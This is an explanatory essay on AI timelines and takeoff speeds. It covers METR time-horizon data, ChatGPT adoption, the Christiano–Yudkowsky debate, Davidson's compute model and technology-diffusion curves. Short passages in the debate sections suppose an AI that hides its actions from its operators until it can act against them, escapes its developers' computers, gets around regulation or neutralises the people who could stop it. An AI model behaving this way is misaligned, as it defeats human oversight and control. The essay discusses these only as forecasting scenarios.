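# Whether weaker AI is widely deployed before strong AI, and how fast profitable technology spreads

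## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) already drafts letters, writes computer code and flags suspicious payments, and the companies that build it hope to make far more capable systems. The question is whether weaker AI will come into wide use before strong AI exists, and how much time will separate the two. Hospitals, banks, factories and governments may have years of experience with limited AI before a far more capable system arrives, or most of them may still be running pilots.

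Many arguments about AI risk assume those years of experience with weaker AI, though the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether to expect them. The dispute became more pressing in late 2026. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that people who fear an AI takeover used to put the worst of it perhaps a decade away but now talk about the next few years, and some about 2027. They are a small group, and other researchers reject many of their premises.

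### Terms

*Weaker AI* here means AI that is useful for many tasks but cannot replace most skilled workers or AI researchers. One example is a program that drafts a doctor's notes for the doctor to correct. The term is unrelated to the philosopher John Searle's "weak AI", which concerns whether a machine has a mind. The best public systems of late 2026 still seem to be weaker AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The tasks came from only one employer, but the six models included the top two on Epoch's index of general capability.

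*Strong AI* means AI able to do nearly all skilled cognitive work, including AI research, or to cause a catastrophe if it acted against its operators. A system that met the first condition could read a hospital's scans, do its accounts and legal work, and design its own successor. A system might meet the second condition well before the first, for example if it could shut down a power grid but not run a law practice.

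Forecasters use several related terms. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also list a more demanding target, AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, which is close to the sense of strong AI used here. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi treats the full automation of AI research as a milestone short of strong AI.

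*Deployment* means putting a system to real use, whether by the public, by firms or inside the company that built it. A bank that switches on an assistant in its call centre has deployed it, and so has an AI company whose engineers write code with an unreleased model. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's first regular use of a technology, such as when a plumber starts sending quotes written by a chatbot. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through a population of possible users, as when contactless payment spread from a few shops to nearly all.

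*Depth of use* is how much of an adopter's work the technology does. Two accountancy firms can both truthfully say they use AI even if one uses it to tidy emails and the other to prepare most of its tax returns. The RAND study is itself an example of deep use, because language models wrote most of its prose. The human researchers supplied the outline, checked the facts and removed citations to papers that did not exist.

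The *early period* is the time between wide deployment of weaker AI and the arrival of strong AI. For cars, it would be the years in which most drivers have automatic braking but no car can yet drive itself everywhere. *Takeoff* is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world, and people call it slow or fast depending on how long it takes. A school could rewrite its courses several times during a twenty-year takeoff, but a one-year takeoff would be over while the same pupils were still in the same classroom. Some authors define takeoff as starting later. Tom Davidson's model, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, covers only the period from human-level to substantially superhuman AI, so a person can consistently expect a long early period and a fast takeoff in Davidson's sense.

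### What "widely deployed" can mean

People usually call a technology widely deployed if many people use it, many firms use it, or it does much of the work. These measures can give very different results. Suppose every nurse in a country asks a chatbot one question a week on her own phone, but no hospital has bought an AI system. Deployment would be 100% counted by nurses and zero counted by hospitals. If half the hospitals then bought a system and used it only to book appointments, a business survey would show 50% adoption, though AI would still do only a tiny share of hospital work.

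AI use also varies by country. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is integrated into widely used products or workflows; and it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Forecasts of AI go wrong, or seem to contradict each other, when people confuse these stages. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND study cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for full automation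 of labour, which also requires firms to put the machines to work, was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, to which such surveys are known to be sensitive, but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

### Four possible orders

With depth separated from mere availability, the future could run in four ways:

- *Deep use first.* Weaker AI does a large share of the work in hospitals, banks and ministries for years before anyone has strong AI.
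- *Shallow use first.* Nearly everyone can get weaker AI for years, but most people and firms use it for small things, and strong AI arrives while that is still so.
- *Strong AI before use.* Strong AI arrives before weaker AI has come into much use of any kind.
- *Strong AI held inside.* Strong AI exists, but its developer keeps it for internal use, and everyone else sees only weaker products.

The last of these can overlap with the others, since a company could withhold a strong system while the public still makes little use of weaker AI. Sarma and colleagues expect that legal, regulatory or strategic reasons might lead a developer to keep an AGI-level system internal for some time. AI companies already do this in a milder form. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that they have internal models more powerful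 than those they sell.

### The two speeds, and a measure of one of them

The early period runs from the date weaker AI becomes widely deployed to the date strong AI arrives. The speed of diffusion determines the first date, and the speed at which capability grows determines the second. If capability grows fast enough, strong AI will already have arrived by the time weaker AI is widely deployed, and there is no early period. American rules can change either date. They shorten the early period if they make a hospital wait three years to buy a diagnostic program, and lengthen it if they slow the training of the most capable models.

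The most quoted figure for the speed of progress in AI capability is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, at which it succeeds half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *H* is the horizon, the fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*), which is one half when *t* = *H*. The constant *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can run by itself; on tasks it completes, an agent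 is typically several times faster than a person.

Horizons have grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on where the fit begins. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. It also estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. A working month of 167 hours is about five doublings longer. Models would reach it in the summer of 2028 if horizons doubled every 196 days, or in February 2027 if they doubled every 89 days.

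Neither date is a forecast of when AI can do a month of anyone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and the human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than a professional doing familiar work. The suite is also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just 5 of those; the other times are estimates. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, it fails too few of the long ones to show at what task length its success rate drops to half. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, and in May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

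The shape of the past trend is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range as their time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that the fits starting in 2023 and 2024 include some easier doublings.

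On November 20, 2026, METR published a newer reading, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but work that calls for judgment lags. In one example it gives, models designed new AI tests and METR's staff found none of them useful. The article gives the original plot's doubling time as four months. METR's 2025 figure was seven months, but its later fit for models since 2023 is close to four.

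For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, doubling times fitted to older models are too long. But the estimate is based on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

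Naam disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that work inside OpenAI and Google shows far shorter horizons than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's own figures support him on the first point. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most on real research work, whereas a model from the previous November had managed more than five hours on METR's tidy tasks. The two sets of human times are not strictly comparable, but one would expect horizons to be shorter on messy work, and messy work is what matters for the arrival of strong AI. Even on that work, the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

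### Wide use has already happened

Diffusion has no single figure like the time horizon, but for one product and one meaning of wide deployment the numbers are plain. IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), collected OpenAI's public statements about how many people use ChatGPT in a week:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
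| December 2024 | 300 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

That is about one in seven people alive, four years after the product's launch. If use means many users, the order *strong AI before use* is no longer possible, and the early period has begun.

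A count of weekly users doesn't show how much each person uses ChatGPT, since someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who works with it all day. Indirect evidence suggests that use is shallow. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2026 that just over 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, which is about one user in twelve. The growth has also come partly from small tasks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that OpenAI's product lead Adam Fry said early users mostly wanted help with writing and code, and that over the past year people had begun using it to look up people, places and products.

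Compare OpenAI's own staff. At list prices, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of the company's agents a day in October, which would pay for ten years of the $20-a-month ChatGPT plan. (Subscribers may use more than they pay for, so the true ratio is smaller, but it would have to shrink enormously to change the picture.)

Depth can also change without any new users. In December OpenAI opened its "dots", agents that run all the time and act without a prompt, to everyone on the $20 plan. A dot can sign in to websites with permission, and some American subscribers can let it make purchases if they confirm each one. The part of the question still open is whether people will hand over much of their work this way, and whether hospitals and banks will do so before strong AI arrives.

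The answer might matter for safety because institutions learn from the systems they use. Operators and regulators could learn from years of heavy use how weaker AI fails while the failures are still small. That use could also make hospitals and ministries dependent on AI and bring in money to build stronger systems sooner. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. A long period of using weaker AI would give governments more evidence before they had to choose, but it is disputed whether that evidence would hold for strong AI.

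## Whether useful weaker systems come before strong ones

ChatGPT has about a billion users, so some weaker AI has come into wide use before strong AI. That does not settle how good weaker AI will get before strong AI overtakes it.

Paul Christiano expects AI systems to become steadily more valuable over a long period, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to change the economy fairly little until one system crosses a threshold and kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a text chat, after Yudkowsky had replied to Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Neither persuaded the other, but they wrote down enough for later readers to check some of their claims.

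### Christiano's argument and his test

Christiano argues that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would still be extremely valuable. Companies can see this, so they will raise money to build and sell it. He concludes that by the time anyone can build strong AI, the world will have lived for years with systems only a little weaker that have already transformed it.

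Christiano argues that if a company could raise $20 billion to train a system able to take over the world, someone could almost certainly have made enormous profits by raising $10 billion six months earlier for a system able to transform the world but not take it over. If nobody did, investors must have missed the opportunity, and he expects them to be looking hard for such opportunities.

The argument that useful weaker systems come before strong ones depends on the claim that a slightly worse system is only slightly less valuable. This is false for some things. A bridge that reaches nine tenths of the way across a river carries no traffic. Christiano thinks such cases are rare in the history of technology. Ships, computers and chess programs improved in small steps and were useful long before they were good. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

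He proposed testing the claim against world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for historical precedents, also gives his companion version, which uses an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, which is growth of just under 3% a year.

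If the growth rate doubled every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and then 100%, output would multiply by 2.2 in the four years before the year of 100% growth, which would pass the test. If the growth rate instead tripled every year, from 4% to 11%, 33% and then 100%, output would rise by less than 60% in the four years before it doubled in one, which would fail the test.

"Slow" is a misleading word for this. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can substitute perfectly for human workers and whose output triples every year. Holding human output at 100 gives these figures:

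| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. So this world passes Christiano's test, though growth reaches 20% only two years before output doubles in a single year. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, it would fail the test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts quotes, reserves "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries and calls one of months or years "moderate", so much of what Christiano calls slow is moderate in Bostrom's terms. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

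### Thresholds

Yudkowsky grants that a slightly worse system comes before a powerful one, but he denies that its effect must be only slightly smaller. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built at the University of Chicago. An hour before it sustained a chain reaction, the pile was nearly able to sustain one but was useless.

If each neutron in a pile produces on average *k* neutrons in the next round, then after *n* rounds the original number has multiplied by *k*^*n*. After ten thousand rounds, a pile with *k* at 0.999 has about one neutron left for every 22,000 it started with, while a pile with *k* a fifth of one percent higher, at 1.001, has about 22,000 for every one it started with.

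His favourite example is the human brain. Chimpanzees have nearly all of its machinery, but they have had less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. The change was also quick by evolutionary standards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that the seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and modern humans are a small part of the 500 million since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI research, which began in the 1950s, is about one year. This conversion is not a serious forecast, but going from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI in a year would fail Christiano's test.

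Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and offspring, not for skill at science or engineering, so a small change could produce a huge gain in those skills. The same summary compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department and then opens one. Its sales would leap, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI companies work directly on making their systems useful, so few such easy gains should remain.

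Yudkowsky replies that human evolution still shows that a leap can happen. A modest addition to a brain built for chimpanzee life was enough to make farming, mathematics and spaceflight possible, so there are designs in which a small change greatly increases ability, and AI researchers could come across one. That seems right, but it shows only that a leap is possible, and Christiano's answer removes most of the reason to expect one.

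The two sides also disagree about which measure of progress has to be smooth. In the comments under the transcript, Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend in how well language models predict text. The writer who posts as gwern replied that nobody had used that trend to say in advance what GPT-3 would be able to do. Even if prediction error falls smoothly, nobody can tell from the curve when a model will learn to do arithmetic or to break out of its developer's computers. The summary of the dispute gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

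Some thresholds depend on the AI's surroundings. Yudkowsky imagines a system that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what it is doing. It has a strong reason to wait, because they would catch it. The improvement that lets it hide everything may be small, but it removes that reason, so the system's behaviour could change completely. That change might not show up beforehand in sales figures.

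### Prototypes and products

The AI products people can buy may not improve smoothly, even if AI capability does. Yudkowsky expects strong AI to appear first as a research prototype, far ahead of anything on the market, because turning a prototype into a product takes time.

He also doubts that investors will have funded the right approach. The world spent far more on other ways of travelling than on the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Similarly, a trillion dollars could go into AI and the decisive system could still come from a small group outside the main effort. He sees AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go, as an example. Many companies were spending billions on better software at the time, but he knows of no other team of 15 that was trying to build such a system with a large company's chips.

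Christiano thinks AlphaGo was a jump because its field had passed from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and he doesn't expect such a jump in a field where many companies already spend all they can. He would not be very surprised if a technology that costs $1 billion a year to develop went from no revenue to $1 billion a year, but he would be surprised if $1 billion of development led to revenue of $100 billion a year. He applies the same reasoning to catastrophe. If a prototype can improve itself beyond human control in a day, then some system years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have done so first.

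This only works if investors know roughly which direction leads to strong AI. Yudkowsky accepts that they might, since chipmaking has advanced for decades through small improvements that everyone in the industry could see coming, and AI could do the same. But he thinks most major advances in technology have not happened that way, and he asks how Christiano could know that AI will.

Christiano also addresses the delay between prototype and product. He argues that current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick, so AI of intermediate ability should take an intermediate time. For example, engineers may need a year to connect a chatbot to a bank's records. An agent that can read the documentation, write the connecting code and test it might need a month, and a better one a few days. If so, stronger systems will spread faster than weaker ones did.

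Yudkowsky thinks most of the delay comes from slow organisations and regulation, not technical difficulty. He expects regulation to block most of AI's economic effect until an AI can get around the rules. Both men could be right about different industries. A software company can let an agent connect itself to everything on the day it arrives, but a hospital that needs someone's approval will wait just as long however good the system is.

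### Self-improvement

Yudkowsky also compares AI that improves AI to the reactor. Progress dies away if each round of improvement sets off a smaller one but grows without limit if each sets off a larger one, and a slight gain in ability can make the difference. He thinks a system that is mediocre at improving itself might exist for a month or an hour before one that is great at it.

Christiano expects the mediocre period to last much longer. At some point, AI will make people and AI together twice as productive at AI research, after accounting for all practical bottlenecks. The next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. He argues that AI overtakes human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so the pace at that point should still be about one doubling a year rather than one every ten seconds.

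Christiano's version also ends in an explosion, but everybody can see it happening over a couple of years. If the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, the whole infinite series adds up to 24 months.

Under questioning, Christiano conceded that his forecast that the field would speed up steadily would be wrong if AI progress ever came to depend mainly on some human gatekeeper. He also conceded that a sudden takeoff becomes very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start. The technology would have kept improving while unused, so its whole effect on research would arrive at once. A restriction on such use, adopted for safety, could therefore produce the jump that Christiano otherwise thinks unlikely if the restriction later collapsed.

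### Kokotajlo's objection to measuring output

Yudkowsky told Christiano that caring about economic output felt alien to him. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues for a similar view in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He thinks the important point is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. That could happen when a hostile system escapes, or years earlier, when less advanced AI changes the course of events for the worse.

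Loss of control and faster growth would both result from more capable AI, each some time after the relevant capability appears. To raise world output, AI has to reach farms, factories and offices in many countries, which takes years. To take control, a system only has to neutralise the people who could stop it. The two may also require different capabilities, since an AI that is superb at persuading voters might add almost nothing to output. Kokotajlo concludes that humans could easily lose control while growth still looks normal.

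Kokotajlo offers European colonization as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and people elsewhere could no longer do much to reverse this. World economic growth didn't pick up much until the nineteenth century. A commenter objected that growth in 1700 was already high by the standards of earlier centuries, so there had been an economic warning sign. Kokotajlo answered that he had picked 1700 because that was when an observer could first have noticed something unusual, and by then the outcome was settled. Conquest by people is a loose analogy for loss of control to machines, but it shows that power can shift a long way before economic output does.

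Christiano still expects growth to speed up first. Companies should be able to develop AI products much faster than they developed past products, so a system could affect the economy in the months or years before a better one replaces it.

Kokotajlo's objection weakens the test more than the argument behind it. Useful systems could precede strong ones, as Christiano says, and people could still lose control while world output was growing at 4% a year. A government that waited for the growth figures before acting might therefore act too late.

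### Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate with numbers rather than analogies how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The passage from human-level to far superhuman AI is a side issue in Davidson's model, although the RAND study treats it as the model's subject. He guesses that this passage would take less than a year.

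His unit is *effective compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms let a company train the same model with half the calculation, its effective compute has doubled. For the largest training run in the world:

effective compute = quality of software × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The length of the takeoff is the distance in effective compute from 20% to 100%, divided by the growth rate of effective compute.

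Davidson's best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight orders plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more steps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cover the distance. Comparisons of brain size with intelligence suggest about two orders. If full automation requires training on tasks that last months rather than seconds, the distance could exceed five orders.

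Davidson's simplest calculation leaves out any help from AI. It assumes effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude take eight years. His full model adds bottlenecks, which raise this to twelve years. It then lets AI do part of the research and add to economic output, which lowers the total to five. When Davidson ran the model many times, drawing inputs from his ranges of uncertainty, the median time was about three years. The time was less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth.

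In the model, AI raises output partly by freeing people for other work. If AI takes over a share *x* of all tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). If AI also does far more of its own tasks than people did, the gain is larger, but the tasks that still need people limit it. With Davidson's preferred figure for that bottleneck, the upper limit is the cube of the lower one. Automating a fifth of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating half multiplies it by between 2 and 8. The same formula applies to research.

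The model also has a version of Yudkowsky's threshold. Davidson estimates, from data he calls shaky, that software quality has doubled about 1.25 times for each doubling of the total software research ever done. If AI did all the research and better software meant proportionally more AI researchers, each doubling in quality would come faster than the last if this number were above one, and progress would slow down if it were below one. The estimate is only a little above one, and a shortage of chips for experiments could still hold research back.

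A model with no jumps, built by someone whose views are much closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's, has a median of three years. It also leaves out the delay between developing a system and deploying it. If firms take several years to deploy AI, most would still be installing 20% systems when 100% systems arrived, and the world could fail Christiano's output test even though capability had risen smoothly.

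Several of the inputs are now out of date. Davidson assumed that investment would surge once people "woke up" to AI's economic potential, which happens around 2034 in his central run. When he wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. By 2025 the largest had used more than 10²⁶. This more than thirtyfold rise in about three years amounts to half an order of magnitude a year from chips and spending alone, not far below the 0.7 a year that he expected from all sources after the surge began. The surge therefore came about a decade earlier than in his central run.

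Davidson's fastest takeoffs depend on companies greatly raising their share of the world's AI chips while AI goes from 20% to 100%. A company can raise its share only until it has most of the chips, so if companies do much of this before AI reaches 20%, they reach 20% sooner but can raise their share less afterward.

His placing of the 20% mark also looks doubtful. In the central run it lies at 10³² calculations with 2020 algorithms. Allowing for better algorithms, the largest runs of 2025 were worth something like 10²⁷, so AI would need another hundred-thousandfold increase merely to start the takeoff. The success of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks makes this hard to believe, at least for AI research. (Completing such tasks is still a long way from replacing the researchers.)

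### The record since 2021

Christiano's most precise forecast was about Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, which he considered almost useless in 2021. He guessed that the value of such tools would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Even starting from $10 million in 2021, that gives $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. In November 2025, six months after its public release, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reached annualized revenue of $1 billion, more than six times the most his forecast implied for all such tools that year.

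The companies' total revenue also grew faster than he had guessed revenue from coding tools would. Anthropic's annual revenue rate went from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August, and it has risen a great deal since. ChatGPT, which did not exist when the two men argued, has 100 million paying users. If each were on the $20-a-month plan, subscriptions alone would bring OpenAI $24 billion a year, though some pay less and others much more.

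Christiano got the rate badly wrong, but the general course of events looks more like what he described than what Yudkowsky did. Coding tools started out poor, improved with each release and earned more as they did. Nobody turned $1 billion of development into $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky predicted very little here. He said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it, so the record fits what he said, as almost any record would. He deserves some credit for saying that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as coding tools.

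The two views differ more clearly on investment. Christiano expected companies to eventually invest trillions of dollars in AI, with revenues perhaps on the same scale. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he could not see where the profits would come from in an economy with so many obstacles. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. This is still short of the trillions Christiano expected, and much of it is spent in the hope of future profits, but companies would not be spending this much if AI earned little until strong AI arrived.

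Competition has done less to erode leads than Christiano assumed. He predicted that Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, would lose its large markup and fall behind other companies exposed to AI, and he was willing to be judged by how its shares performed against those of the chipmaker TSMC. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose several times as much as TSMC's. His argument depends on rivals catching up with whoever is ahead, so this is evidence against it, though from only one company.

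Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to a proper bet over mathematics. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that by the end of 2025 an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Christiano first said less than 4% and later 8%. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Both men had thought this unlikely, but the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, using Christiano's later estimate. However, the winning systems were general language models, closely related to the ones those companies were already selling. The leap in ability came from an area already attracting heavy commercial investment, where Christiano expects progress to happen, rather than from an unusual prototype outside it.

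Driverless cars do not yet settle this question. Christiano thought they would very likely be in broad use before the end, and Yudkowsky thought ten years was enough time for many countries to approve them. Driverless taxis now operate in some cities.

World output also fits both views. It has grown at about 3% a year since the rebound from the pandemic. Yudkowsky expects normal growth until catastrophe, and Christiano expects it until AI does a large share of the world's work, which it does not yet do. They agreed that a year of 10% world growth would be a sign to watch for. Christiano thought such a year very likely before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused one, it would sound much more like Christiano's forecast than his own.

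## How profitable technologies spread

Davidson's model leaves out the time firms take to adopt a working technology, which can be many years even when the technology is clearly profitable. In the 1930s, American farmers began to buy hybrid corn seed, which is bred by crossing inbred lines and yields 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957) cites estimates that Kansas farmers earned 300 to 1,000% on the extra cost of the seed. Even so, they took about ten years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual hybrid acreage.

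### The logistic curve

One explanation is that people wait to see a technology work for somebody else. Suppose farmers try hybrid seed only after seeing it in a neighbour's field. Adoption is slow at first because few fields have the seed, and slow at the end because few farmers are left to switch. It is fastest in the middle, when many farmers have switched and many others still can.

Let *P* be the share of possible users who have adopted. If each holdout's chance of adopting in a given year is proportional to *P*, and holdouts make up a share 1 − *P* of the population, then adoption rises at the rate

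d*P*/d*t* = *bP*(1 − *P*)

where *b* is the rate constant. With *b* at 0.5 a year, adoption rises by 4.5 percentage points a year when it stands at 10%, by 12.5 points when it stands at 50%, and by 4.5 points again at 90%. The solution is the logistic curve:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

The constant *a* only moves the curve earlier or later. Each year the odds of adoption, *P*/(1 − *P*), grow by the same factor, and their natural logarithm rises by *b*. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, which is 81 times as high. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so getting from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/*b* years. That is 8.8 years if *b* is 0.5 and 4.4 years if *b* is 1. Before that, getting from 1% to 10% takes 2.4/*b* years, during which the technology can easily look like a failure.

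A logistic curve can't start from zero, because with no users there is nobody to copy. In 1969 the marketing scientist Frank Bass added people who adopt without copying anyone, perhaps because they saw an advertisement:

d*P*/d*t* = (*p* + *qP*)(1 − *P*)

Here *p* is the strength of outside influence and *q* is the strength of imitation. If *p* is zero, this is the logistic equation again. With *p* at 0.03 and *q* at 0.38, typical values for consumer goods, half the population has adopted after about six and a half years. Tripling *p* cuts that to just under four years. A software company that adds a chatbot to a program with hundreds of millions of users raises *p* greatly, because those users encounter the chatbot whether or not anyone they know has tried it.

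Adoption can follow an S-shaped curve even when people don't copy each other. In his work on the mechanical reaper, the economic historian Paul David assumed that farmers knew all about the machine and chose whatever was most profitable. A reaper cost as much for a small farm as for a large one, so at first it was profitable only on farms with a lot of grain to cut. As farm labour became more expensive relative to reapers, the machine became profitable on smaller farms too. If most farms are medium-sized, adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

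The shape of the curve therefore does not show why adoption was delayed. The cause matters for AI because publicity speeds adoption when firms do not know about a technology, but not when switching would still cost them more than they would gain.

### Profit and speed on the farm

Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each of 31 states and 132 districts within them. Since hybrids were not profitable on every farm, he let each curve level off at a ceiling *K* below 100%, which means multiplying the formula above by *K*. Three numbers then describe each state's curve: the date on which the state reached 10% of its ceiling, the rate constant *b*, and the ceiling *K*. The table gives some of his results, with the years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling calculated as 4.4/*b*.

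| State | Reached 10% of ceiling | Rate constant *b* | Years from 10% to 90% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 91% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Georgia's farmers started planting hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa's, mostly because they had to wait for suitable seed. Each hybrid suits only a certain length of growing season, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to sell the most, and the South had no satisfactory hybrids before the mid-1940s. Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing. A language model is similar, because a hospital cannot use one to check prescriptions until somebody has built a prescription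 checker with it.

Once good seed was available, its profitability explains much of the difference in speed. Griliches measured profitability by the extra bushels a farmer got from each acre and by the number of acres of corn on the average farm. Across the districts, after he had adjusted *b* for the ceiling, he found roughly that

*b* is proportional to (acres per farm)^0.44 × (extra bushels per acre)^0.70

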